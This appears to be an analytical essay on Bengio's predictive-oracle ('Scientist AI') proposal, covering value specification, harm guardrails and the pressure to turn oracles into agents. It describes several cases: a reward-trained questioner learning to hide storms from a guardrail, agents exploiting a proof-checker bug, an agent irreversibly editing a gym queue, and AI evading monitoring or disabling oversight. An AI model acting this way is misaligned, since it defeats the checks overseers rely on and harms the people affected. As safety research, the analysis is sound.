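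He suggests two sources for such behaviour. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, much of which comes from people pursuing goals, so the model also learns patterns of goal-seeking. They then use *reinforcement learning*, trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to teach the model to reason, complete tasks with tools, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. After training, the model continues to behave as if it were still being rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, so a model may pursue them even though nobody asked it to.

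The reward for approval could affect even a simple forecast. Suppose the manager consults such a system, and it has learned that people in her position dislike being told to open the gates because the farmers complain. If it reports a 6% flood risk with the gates closed, when the true figure is 10%, her expected cost for closing them falls from 10.5 to 6.5. This is below the 7 for opening them, so she keeps them closed. Her decision has changed because of how the system was trained, even though her utility function is the same.

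For such systems, the first premise is false, and the questioner is not the only source of goals. Bengio presents his account of the causes as hypotheses, and he leads the organisation that is developing an alternative. The incidents don't test that alternative, because the agents involved had learned from both imitation and rewards for results. A pure predictor would have neither kind of training, so the agents' behaviour is not evidence about whether it would acquire goals.

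Bengio and colleagues propose a closer comparison, in which researchers would further train an existing language model on attributed claims with LawZero's objective and check whether it became safer and more accurate. This would still be indirect evidence, because Scientist AI itself is not meant to start from a model that has learned to imitate people.

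## Whether the problem of specifying values moves to the questioner

Suppose training goes as LawZero hopes, and the oracle has no goals and forecasts accurately. The questioner still has to decide what she wants. According to the fifth premise, she must specify it as carefully as developers would have to specify the goals of an AI agent. If that is right, the questioner has to do the hardest part of the work even when the predictor is disinterested.

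### Two plans for a lake

A warden wants to clear the waterweed from a lake before summer. Under plan A, a crew cuts the weed and hauls it out. Under plan B, the crew treats the lake with weedkiller, which works better but may kill the fish.

| | Plan A: cutting | Plan B: weedkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearing the weed | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of killing the fish | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Score if only the weed counts | 0.80 | 0.95 |
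| Score if losing the fish costs three times what a clear lake is worth | 0.77 | 0.05 |

If the warden asks only how likely each plan is to clear the weed, she gets 0.80 and 0.95 and chooses the weedkiller. Both answers are accurate, but neither covers the effect on the fish, because she didn't ask about it.

Now suppose she does ask about the fish, and she considers losing them three times as bad as a clear lake is good. Plan A scores 0.80 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.77 and plan B scores 0.95 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.05, so she chooses plan A, the cutting crew. Switching from A to B adds 0.15 to the chance of a clear lake and 0.29 to the risk to the fish, so A is better whenever losing the fish is more than about half (0.15 ÷ 0.29) as bad as a clear lake is good. She therefore needs only a rough idea of her values, as long as she remembers to ask about the fish.

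### Wishes and cures

The best-known argument that people cannot rely on remembering to specify everything they value is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man in a wheelchair sees that his mother is trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so he makes a reset less likely the farther his mother is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

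Each condition added to the wish rules out one bad way of granting it and leaves the others possible. The wisher wants his mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified, and he would accept the death of the family dog but perhaps not of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Yudkowsky also explains why requests seem safer than they are. A neighbour who heard the man shout for help would never consider blowing up the building, so the man has no reason to mention it. Yudkowsky compares this to a mistake in biology. Some early biologists expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters tried this in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

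The same incomplete wish can be fairly safe or deadly, though, depending on how strongly the pump favours greater distances. Suppose firefighters have a 10% chance of carrying the mother 50 metres away, and an explosion has a 0.1% chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the pump stops resetting as soon as she is outside, a rescue is a hundred times as likely as an explosion. If the pump is instead a thousand times as likely to accept 100 metres as 50, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue.

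*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, raises a similar worry about LawZero's design. It argues that if someone asked Scientist AI "How can cancer be cured?", the system would output a sequence of steps, which could include making an AI agent to solve cancer. Anyone who followed those steps would then have the dangerous agent that Scientist AI was supposed to replace.

A predictive oracle can't answer that question, because a "how" question doesn't contain a statement that could be true or false. The nearest query is "If we carry out this plan, will there be a cure by 2040?" Someone has to supply the plan, but a program can generate thousands of plans and submit each one to the oracle. Suppose the oracle gives a 15% chance of a cure if we fund more clinical trials and a 60% chance if we build a superhuman research agent. Both figures may be right, but the query is only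 about a cure, so a cure counts even if the agent later escapes human control.

So the objection still holds, although it isn't evidence about the oracle's motives. The oracle would give the same 60% to someone asking in order to stop the project. Unlike the Outcome Pump, the oracle also lets a person refuse to act on its answer. A sponsor who reads "build a superhuman agent" can cross it out. But she may not recognise the same proposal on page 900 of a plan, where it appears as instructions for the laboratory to automate its experiments and let the software buy whatever computing power it needs.

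### Asking about side effects

The warden can ask about the fish and anything else that comes to mind. Extra queries take little effort, and an honest predictor has no incentive to understate a risk.

Suppose somebody suggests plan C, stocking the lake with carp that eat waterweed. The oracle gives it a 0.97 chance of clearing the weed and only a 0.005 chance of killing the other fish. The plan scores 0.97 − 3 × 0.005 = 0.955, far better than cutting. But the carp also have a 0.60 chance of eating the reeds where the birds nest. If losing the reeds is twice as bad as a clear lake is good, the real score is 0.955 − 1.2, or about −0.25. The warden would have chosen cutting if she had asked about the reeds, but she only thought to ask about the weed and the fish.

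The system could help by suggesting what to ask. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the larger plan will fail, but welcomes what appears to be LawZero's short-term plan to train a language model to hypothesise what might go wrong with a user's request. In the lake example, such a model might mention the reeds at once.

The model might also list muddier water, fewer frogs, more herons, a new smell in August and lower rents for boathouses. Every plan has countless effects, and most of them don't matter to anyone. To put the reeds near the top of the list, the model needs information about what the warden cares about. It can get this from what people have written about lakes, which will work well if her concerns are ordinary. If she is looking after a rare snail that nobody has written about, she will still have to mention it herself.

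### Judging the plans one at a time

People often recognise a bad plan even when they couldn't have said in advance what would make a plan bad. If the warden reads a full forecast of life at the lake under plan C, she may notice that the birds are missing even though nobody had thought to list them as a concern. She doesn't have to write her values down first. The Outcome Pump doesn't allow this kind of check, because it acts before anyone sees what it will do.

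This works for as many plans as she can read. At ten minutes each, she can read 48 in an eight-hour day, which is less than six bits of selection. A thousand plans would take her about a month, and a million would take more than eighty years. She could have a program pick the ten plans most likely to clear the weed and read only those, but all ten might use weedkiller, and then she could only reject them.

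People will also face pressure to skip the reading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver towards autonomous systems, even though AI may not strictly need to be an agent to outperform people. A decision about a lake can wait a month, but a trading firm that waited that long would lose to faster competitors.

Inspectors can misjudge a future even when they have time to read about it. A malicious designer who could propose any future but could not lie about it would choose one that delights inspectors wherever they are likely to look and hides the misery elsewhere. Writers on AI safety call this a *siren world*. If such futures are possible, a wide enough search for the future that inspectors like best will find one, even without a malicious designer.

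Most futures that win such a search would be *marketing worlds*, which have no hidden horror but do well because everything in them goes into making a good impression. A future where people really are happy may look less impressive, because they don't spend their time convincing visitors of it. At the lake, the warden might check the view from the jetty in July and the letters from residents. The plan that impresses her most could be to drag the weed to the far shore before each visit and pay residents to write favourable letters.

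In the reservoir case, a program that compared many actions was likely to pick one that the predictor had overrated. Here the mistake is the warden's, and the predictor may answer all her questions correctly, so better forecasts don't remove the problem.

Suppose one plan in a million would fully convince the questioner but turn out terribly. A search through a thousand plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, while a search through ten million will almost certainly include one. How she chooses from the list also matters. Suppose a million plans include one terrible plan that she would score 99 out of 100 and ten thousand good ones that she would score between 90 and 95. If she takes the highest-scoring plan, she gets the terrible one. If she picks at random from all the plans scoring above 90, her chance of getting it is one in 10,001.

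Accepting any plan that is good enough therefore protects her, but she gives up the best of the good plans and has to know what mark is good enough. It also protects only the things she considers when marking. If she ignores the reeds when marking, a random plan above 90 will be as good or bad for them as such plans usually are. She could instead limit which plans go on the list. Ten yes-or-no decisions about cutting, dredging and planting make 1,024 plans, all combinations of measures she understands.

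### Asking what people would approve of

A system that can predict so much should be able to predict what people value, but an agent may know exactly what people value and still pursue something else. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to predict human values, and that his point was about how much one has to get it to *want*.

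This distinction helps the case for oracles. A predictive oracle doesn't need to want what the warden wants, so its knowledge of human values is useful as soon as she can ask about it. She can ask a question as short as "Would the residents approve of this plan?" and the oracle can draw on everything it has learned about residents to answer.

But it isn't yet one question. Suppose that the oracle predicts the following approval rates, all correctly.

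| Whose approval, and when | Plan A: cutting | Plan B: weedkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who have read a one-page summary | 60% | 75% |
| Residents who have spent a week with all the forecasts | 70% | 35% |
| Anglers who have spent the same week | 85% | 5% |
| Residents thirty years after the plan, few of whom remember any fish | 65% | 80% |

The warden has to choose a row herself. More predictions won't settle the choice, because each row is a correct answer to a different question.

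If she favours the weedkiller because she wrongly thinks it can't harm fish, what she would choose after learning the truth is a good guide to what she wants. It is less clear whether her opinion after a month of debate would be as good a guide, because the debate would teach her more facts but might also make her care more about anglers. The oracle could forecast her opinion on every day of that month, but the forecasts wouldn't settle which day's opinion should count.

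Another difficulty is that the training data usually contain no established truth about what people actually want, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours. They contain only records of what people said, and these often conflict. A resident who writes that he loves the fish may love them, or he may dislike the weedkiller company. The predictor assigns a probability to each explanation, but considerable uncertainty could remain. Bengio and colleagues also limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. A forecast of how residents would vote meets this condition more clearly than a claim about what they really want.

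A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval brings back the problem of marketing worlds, and asking about approval after the plan has been carried out makes the problem worse. In the Outcome Pump story, the device has an Emergency Regret Button and makes any future in which its owner presses the button extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it. A plan can similarly avoid complaints by leaving nobody able to complain. The warden would do better to ask what people as they are today would say about the plan if they knew its effects, because then the plan can't change the people who judge it. She still has to decide who should judge and how much to tell them.

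### Ruling out one harm

The questioner can set a limit on one harm, as the reservoir manager could with floods, instead of describing everything that matters. If the warden refuses any plan with more than a 5% chance of killing the fish, she rules out plan B and is left with plan A. She doesn't have to weigh the fish against the weed, and any limit between 1% and 30% gives the same result.

She still made a crude version of the comparison when she chose the limit. A plan D with a 0.99 chance of clearing the lake and a 0.06 chance of killing the fish would score 0.81 by her own values, slightly better than cutting, but the limit would exclude it. A limit of 0.5% would exclude cutting too, and the weed would stay.

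LawZero's guardrail follows the same idea, with a different measure. Bengio and colleagues start from a harmful event H and compare its probability if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system withholds it. They measure the difference in log-odds:

rise = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is the probability of H with the answer and *p*₀ the probability without it. If the answer makes H less likely, the rise counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer when the rise reaches a threshold, α.

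| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 91% | 41 | 2.3 |

An increase in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about ten, which raises their natural logarithm by about 2.3. The measure is stricter about rare harms than common ones. With α at 0.1, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.12% but release one that raises it from 50% to 52%, although the second adds a hundred times as much risk. This suits catastrophes, which should already be very improbable. For an everyday harm, such as accidents on a busy road, a limit on the added risk would make more sense.

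Suppose that the fish in the lake have a 0.5% chance of dying if the warden gets no answer, and that she will carry out any plan she receives. Releasing plan A raises the log-odds of the fish dying by 0.7 and releasing plan B raises them by 4.4, so any α between these figures allows A and blocks B. But the guardrail's estimate depends on how likely the warden is to follow the plan after reading it. If there were only a 1% chance that she would follow plan B, releasing it would raise the log-odds by 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 for plan A, the safer plan that she would certainly follow.

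The rule also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is cautious. This is true at the lake, where the worst result is another summer of weed. At the reservoir, withholding an answer during a storm could keep the gates closed and leave the town with a 10% risk of flooding. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a safe default action. Somebody has to make another value judgement to decide which default is safe.

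Small risks can also add up. If the effects accumulate, thirty answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.1 raise its probability from 0.1% to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed total among the answers the system gives over a limited period, but anyone who does this must first establish how the separate increases combine.

### How good the definition of harm has to be

Bengio and colleagues want people to choose H, because the choice is normative, and let them write it in ordinary language. They concede that they have not solved how to choose the right H. They write that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. But they maintain that H doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes, since it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

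The concession seems right. If H covered everything that people would seriously regret, anyone could give a powerful search any goal, as long as it kept H improbable, and the worst result would be a plan that achieved very little. Writing such an H would be as hard as writing Yudkowsky's complete wish.

The claim that an imperfect H is good enough holds for the predictor. Engineers don't reward the predictor for getting plans past the guardrail, so its training doesn't push it to exploit gaps in the wording. A harm left out of H then does damage only when a question happens to involve it.

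The questioner may have such a reason. Suppose H is "the fish die". If the warden compares cutting with weedkiller, it doesn't matter that H leaves out the reeds. If her program writes a million plans and keeps the most effective one that passes the guardrail, it will favour plans that clear the weed by damaging something H doesn't mention, because those plans have fewer restrictions to work around. She hasn't asked for this and may not know it is happening. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because the prediction that the fish will live is already correct. So how good H needs to be depends on how extensively the questioner searches.

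A vague H can do better than a precise one. If the warden writes "serious damage to the lake", the predictor should average over the possible meanings, as with the question of whether the dam was safe. If it gives equal weight to dead fish and lost reeds, the carp have a 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 chance of causing serious damage. That is well above a 5% limit, so she has ruled out the harm to the reeds without thinking of it. But if "damage" usually means dead fish, and the reeds get a weight of only 5%, the chance falls to about 3.5%, which is under the limit, and the carp are released.

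People can agree on H more easily when the harm is a catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off the monitoring. Almost nobody wants that. A list of such events is much shorter than a complete account of human values, but it also protects much less, and a plan that ruined every lake in the country could pass it.

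### What moves, what shrinks and what stays the same size

Developers of an AI agent have to state what they want and then get the agent to pursue it. With a predictive oracle, the second task disappears if training does leave the predictor without goals. The first task remains, but its parts change in different ways.

| Part of the task | Who does it with an oracle | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
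| Choosing the goal | The questioner | Moves, at the same size |
| Weighing the goal against known harms | The questioner | Moves and shrinks |
| Thinking of the harms | The questioner, and whoever writes H | Shrinks for a short list of plans, but not for a very long one |
| Deciding whose approval counts and how much risk to accept | Whoever writes the query or sets the limit | Stays the same size |

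Weighing the outcomes becomes a smaller task because small mistakes in the weights do little harm. Suppose the warden can also use two weaker doses of weedkiller. Cutting and the three doses, from weakest to strongest, now have a 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 chance of clearing the lake, with risks to the fish of 0.01, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.30. She counts losing the fish as three times as bad as a clear lake is good, so she prefers cutting, which scores 0.77. If she had carelessly written two instead of three, she would have chosen the weakest dose, which scores 0.76 by her real values, only 0.01 less than cutting. If she had left out the fish, she would have chosen the strongest dose, which scores 0.05, or 0.72 less than cutting.

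If the forecast for her chosen plan bothers her, she can also change a weight and recalculate before anyone alters the lake. The developers of an agent may not get that chance if the agent has already acted or resists correction.

The fifth premise is therefore false for a warden who compares a few plans, reads the forecasts and can stop the work in the first week. She doesn't need to spell out her values any more fully than a careful person would for any important decision. The premise is close to true for someone who has a program search millions of plans and carry out the top-ranked one without anyone reading it. The search then optimizes the stated goal as hard as an agent would, and is just as likely to cause harms that nobody mentioned.

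### Questioners who mean harm

The warden cares about many things and may forget one. Someone who cares about very little has less to specify. The saboteur at the reservoir needs to ask only about the flood risk for each action and his chances of getting caught. A weedkiller salesman who doesn't care about fish can stop asking once he has the 0.95. An oracle is therefore easier for both of them to use than for the warden.

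A guardrail can stop some of this if the saboteur doesn't control it. One of LawZero's examples of H is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold, and that actor may be a third party. The guardrail can also consider past queries. A burglar might ask for the safe owner's birthday, then the name of her dog, then when she goes on holiday. Each answer reveals little alone, but the predicted risk of a burglary should rise if the earlier questions are in the context. He can avoid this by opening a new account for each question. The guardrail also has to predict what he intends, because the owner's sister might ask the same things for innocent reasons.

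LawZero's guarantees don't cover people who misuse an honest predictor. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

He now thinks it "probably even more likely" that a small group will use AI to concentrate power than that people will lose control of it. This could lead to a worldwide dictatorship, which he expects would be harder to overthrow than twentieth-century dictatorships because its rulers could use AI to watch the population, shape public opinion, find their opponents and build weapons. If such rulers were posing the questions, a more accurate oracle and a more careful statement of their goals would make the outcome worse.

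He gave no figures, and the comparison partly reflects his confidence in his own work. He said he now sees a way to avoid at least unintended loss of control, which lowers that risk without raising the risk of dictatorship. Someone who doubts that Scientist AI will work, or that companies will adopt it in time, could share all his fears about dictatorship and still rank loss of control first.

Because technical safety doesn't address this, Bengio also wants international agreements, so that no single party can decide what to do with very capable AI. In the simplest treaty he described, countries that develop advanced AI would promise to do so safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. Negotiators would face the warden's problem on a larger scale. A country whose AI designs the cheapest medicines may take over the world market for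 them, and the treaty would have to specify whether that counts as domination.

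## When the questioner is a program

A person who asks an oracle what a plan would lead to can reject the plan because they dislike the forecast. A program can also choose questions and act on the answers, but it rejects a plan only for reasons that someone has written or trained into it. Most questioners will be part person and part program, because programs can take over the person's tasks one at a time.

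### Four questioners at one reservoir

Suppose the reservoir's gates can move once an hour, which makes 168 settings a week. The same predictor could serve four different questioners.

| Questioner | Where the goal is recorded | Who can read or change it | Settings that no person considers singly | What stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who reads every answer | In her head | She can | None | She stops asking |
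| A manager who approves finished weekly plans | In the program's ranking rule, and in her reasons for refusing | Anyone with access can edit the rule; only she knows her reasons | 168, under one approval | She refuses the plan |
| A fixed program with a written goal | In a few lines of code | Anyone with access to the file | 168 | A stopping rule, a guardrail or the off switch |
| A trained model that writes its own questions | Partly in its instructions, partly in its weights | Anyone can read the instructions; engineers can change the weights only by further training | 168, and the choice of every question | The same, if its questions and actions leave those controls working |

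The fixed program's goal is the easiest of the four to read. Anyone can find the value of 50 for lost crops in a script, but not in the deputy's head. An inspector can also see what is missing, since a script with no entry for crops gives them no weight. But with a program, the town loses the person who looks at the river at night and notices things the script doesn't cover.

The manager who approves weekly plans does less of the selection than the program that ranks them. If the program searches a million plans and offers her the best ones in order, its ranking rule applies about 20 bits of selection. If she refuses four plans and accepts the fifth, she adds at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Those bits can still matter a great deal if she refuses plans for a reason that the rule leaves out.

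### Agency in code that people can read

One objection to LawZero's design is that competitive AI has to run experiments, gather information and adapt, so a system without goals would lose to one with them. Bengio and colleagues reply in an appendix to their 2026 paper that something does have to act, but the scaffold or people outside the system can do so instead of the predictor.

Every choice the scaffold makes must then follow explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on fixed data, results on fixed tests and the predictor's own estimates of harm. These all measure accuracy or safety, and none is a goal like saving the crops. The paper presents this requirement as sufficient for its own analysis and leaves the rules for more capable agents to later work. The reservoir script is therefore in the spirit of the proposal, but the safety argument doesn't cover it, however readable it is.

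Bengio and colleagues also set conditions on using tools such as searches and simulations. A tool may reduce the predictor's error on the current query, and it may supply information only as context for that query. A newly fetched document must first go through the step that records its contents as somebody's claims. If engineers train a component to choose which tools to use, they should define its success as lower training loss, not as an effect on the world.

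This last condition is stricter than rewarding accurate forecasts. Suppose engineers score such a component by how well the predictor forecasts whether the town will flood tonight. With the gates closed, the honest forecast is 10%, and its average squared error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If the component uses a tool to open the gates, the risk falls to 2% and the error to about 0.02. The component would learn to open the gates because that makes the outcome easier to predict. Under LawZero's training loss, an answer of 10% is already perfect if the posterior is 10%, so opening the gates would not reduce the loss.

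Readable code is reassuring only if it determines the system's important choices. A short script can list gate settings, but it can't write a plan for developing a vaccine. Someone could write a script that prompts a large trained model for a plan, queries the predictor about whether the plan is dangerous, and carries it out if not. An auditor could understand every line of that script in a minute and still know almost nothing about what the system will try to do, because the plan comes from the trained model.

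### A questioner trained on results

Bengio and colleagues trace their worries about misaligned AI to *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They argue that training can create it by rewarding outputs for their effects. Their argument mainly concerns models that answer questions, but it applies equally to a model that generates them.

Suppose engineers reward a questioner whenever the crops survive, and rely on a guardrail to block any gate setting with a flood risk above 5%. On a stormy night, if a questioner mentions the storm, the oracle predicts a 10% flood risk with the gates closed. The guardrail blocks that setting, the gates open, and the crops survive half the time.

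The questioner could instead ask about "the usual overnight setting" without mentioning the weather. If one night in ten is stormy, the honest answer is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 (1.9%). The guardrail lets the gates stay closed, and the crops survive 95% of the time.

At first the questioner might accidentally leave out the weather on one stormy night in a hundred. But if engineers repeatedly retrain it on the stormy nights when the crops survived, each round multiplies the odds of the omission by 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9. After eight rounds it leaves out the weather 63% of the time, and after fifteen rounds more than 99%. Nobody told the questioner to hide storms, and the predictor answered every question honestly. The town now has a 10% flood risk on nearly every stormy night.

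Engineers could prevent this particular trick by having a separate program add the weather to every query. *AI Safety*, a September 2026 paper by Qinghua Lu and Yoshua Bengio, describes such a component, called the context assembly. In their design, people choose the goal, the limits on what the system may do, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. The scaffold makes the plans, and a *harness* controls which tools, permissions and network connections the scaffold can use. The harness can request a new plan or refer a decision to a person.

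They also suggest monitoring the agent through a one-way channel that it can't detect, because a capable agent might behave differently when it knows that someone is watching. A twenty-line script wouldn't need a hidden monitor. The precaution makes sense only if the agent might have aims that its designers didn't write down, so the design allows for trained questioners as well as ones whose code people can read.

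The July paper leaves safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work, although Bengio was optimistic in April about an agentic version of Scientist AI. The paper also leaves open whether its guarantees hold when several predictors interact, which matters if one copy answers the questions and another acts as the guardrail.

### A change in ability or a change in aims

A new questioner can make the same predictor more useful, change the goal it serves, or both. At the reservoir, a script that compares weekly plans will probably prevent more floods than one that evaluates only the next hour. Both scripts are written to keep the town dry, so they differ only in ability. Editing the script to protect the crops instead would change its aim.

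Instructions alone don't determine what a trained questioner will do. *From AGI to ASI* describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Many others copied the trick, but some agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

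The agents had the same task but reacted to the bug in opposite ways, so the stated goal alone can't explain what each did. But it's hard to say whether their aims differed. The agents that cheated may have had a goal other than producing proofs, or they may have interpreted the task as passing the checker.

Changing only the goal would be more informative. Suppose engineers choose 100 stormy nights on which the gates should be closed to save the crops but open to save the town. If they change a script's goal from saving the crops to saving the town, the script opens the gates on all 100 nights. A trained questioner given the same new instruction might open them on only 70. It may have kept some of its old aim, or it may not have worked out that open gates protect the town. If the engineers add that fact to its instructions and it still keeps the gates closed on 30 nights, a leftover aim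 becomes the more likely explanation.

### Oracles that ask their own questions

So far the questioner and the oracle have been separate, and an inspector could keep a list of every query. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, analyses systems where this is not true. Wang uses "oracle" more broadly than Bengio does, to mean a component that a program can query but can't look inside.

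A *stationary* oracle draws its answer to a given query from the same distribution every time, even if it consults several models. An *agentic* oracle can take a goal from the query, break it into parts, write its own intermediate queries, check the results, revise its plan and decide when to stop. Wang also counts an oracle as agentic if it can access an environment, such as files or a database, even if it can't change anything there. An agentic oracle may keep a hidden state between calls, so the same query can get a different answer the next day.

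At the reservoir, a script could send such an oracle the single request "Keep the town dry this week". The oracle would then generate the questions about floods that the manager used to type in. The script would receive only the final response, and perhaps a bill for a lot of computing. The request doesn't mention crops, so how much they matter would depend on the oracle.

Scientist AI also generates intermediate statements, through its Explainer, but it seems to be stationary by Wang's definition because it keeps no state between queries and uses a fixed procedure to average over the statements. If engineers let the Explainer pursue a goal over many rounds and decide when to stop, the system would become agentic even if it still reported each probability honestly.

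Wang shows that an oracle that stores its earlier work can sometimes do the same task to the same standard with fewer *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI companies typically charge for. Suppose a log gains one entry an hour, and a predictor without memory needs the week's whole log so far each time. By the end of the week, the script has sent it 1 + 2 + … + 168 = 14,196 log entries, compared with 168 for an oracle that stores them. LawZero's requirement that the predictor keep no state can therefore make it more expensive to use, and a customer might well prefer the cheaper system.

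Agentic oracles that can change their environment also bring what Wang calls *goal-loss risk*. A wrong answer from a stationary oracle usually requires only another query, but a wrong action can make the goal impossible to reach. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success, a 9% chance of a harmless failure and a 1% chance of doing irreversible damage. With unlimited retries, the system has a 0.90 ÷ 0.91, or about 98.9%, chance of eventually completing a step, but only about a 58% chance of completing 50 such steps in a row.

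*AI Safety* repeats an ABC News report of an AI agent causing minor but irreversible damage. An Australian user who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked the agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. He had asked whether a move was possible, and a predictive oracle would have answered with a probability instead of changing the queue.

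### Why people hand over the questioning

The best-known argument that separate oracles won't last is in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The argument is partly economic and cites *Amdahl's law*, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, speeding up the trading program can't make decisions more than twice as fast.

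The case for replacing a human questioner with a program depends on whether involving the person mainly adds work or delay. If the reservoir manager spends ten minutes on each of the 168 weekly settings, she spends 28 hours a week on them. If she instead spends ten minutes approving a single weekly plan, she saves nearly all of that time, and removing her altogether would save only ten minutes more. A trading firm can't use this compromise if its rivals act within a fraction of a second.

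Even at the reservoir, a plan written on Monday can't respond to unexpected rain on Wednesday unless it contains rules, such as "open the gates when the level reaches 80 metres". A manager who approves enough of these rules is approving a program. Her weekly approval can then become a formality without anyone deciding to remove her.

The person may also come to add little. Gwern describes this happening in teams of people and chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the people mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the people on the other side made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The aim of winning stayed the same while the value of the human questioner fell, though this isn't a controlled comparison because the programs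 were improving throughout.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI also weakens the skills people need to oversee it. A manager who has approved 200 good plans in a row may be unable to recognise the first bad one. They want designers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, for instance by building in ways to practise critical judgement.

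*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the arrangement with a human in the loop unstable, because individual firms gain by deploying work that nobody has verified. It also warns against using AI to check AI when both have the same blind spots. Suppose the questioner and the guardrail each miss one bad plan in a hundred. Both will miss the same plan one time in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in a hundred if the same misunderstanding causes both mistakes. Lu and Bengio therefore want to combine the predictor's checks with other, partly independent controls.

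Accurate forecasts could give the manager a reason to remove herself from the process. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks an AI for the best plan already has one unusually effective resource, the AI itself, so a program that writes plans might suggest using it. Suppose the oracle predicts a 97% chance of a year without floods if the script runs the gates alone and 95% if the manager approves every setting. If her utility function counts only floods, she should hand over the gates. She has a good reason to keep her job only if she also values being able to stop the script.

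Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. For example, suppose a dam starts to leak when the water reaches one of 1,024 possible levels. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds that level in ten tests, while someone who tests in a fixed order from the bottom may need about a thousand.

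This is a strong argument for choosing questions well, but a separate program could choose the levels to test, and the predictor would need no goals for the dam. A separate program could also do much of what Gwern counts as action, such as deciding which part of an input deserves more computation. His example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is harder to answer this way. AlphaGo first reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. If the best questioners also have to learn from results, people who want the best performance will be drawn to the kind of questioner whose goals are hardest to identify.

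Gwern argues more generally that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument concerns only performance. An agent that could match an oracle's forecasts without acting might still act, and the oracle's appeal was that nobody would have to rely on it to choose not to.

AI companies are already moving toward agents, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, because users want them and selling them makes business sense. *From AGI to ASI* allows that accidents, regulation or a public backlash could slow AI development. But it warns that economic and military competition might override these pressures, since countries and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to displace those that refuse them.

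### Stopping at oracles

Steven Byrnes replied in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that competition was a poor reason to give up on oracles. He assumed that researchers could build an honest and capable oracle, and argued only that it would be worth having. In a note added in 2022, he said that the post contains some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

His main point was that people will have to agree on a limit somewhere, because however capable a safe AI is, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because they could already provide many of the benefits, including advice on how to build safer agents. He also expected that turning an oracle into an unrestrained agent would be technically harder than removing an agent's restraints, since a rogue employee might just delete them.

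For a predictive oracle, that barrier looks low, since a short script can question the oracle and act on its answers. Writing good plans for the script to compare may be much harder, though. Byrnes said the barrier was probably not that high and would depend on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it.

*llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that stopping at oracles could make matters worse. If planning tools become very good before agents arrive, the first agents can use them immediately. The post raises the option of speeding up research on agents and slowing down research on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the available plans are still weak. This would hasten the arrival of the systems that worry people most, and it makes sense only to someone confident that nobody can prevent them.

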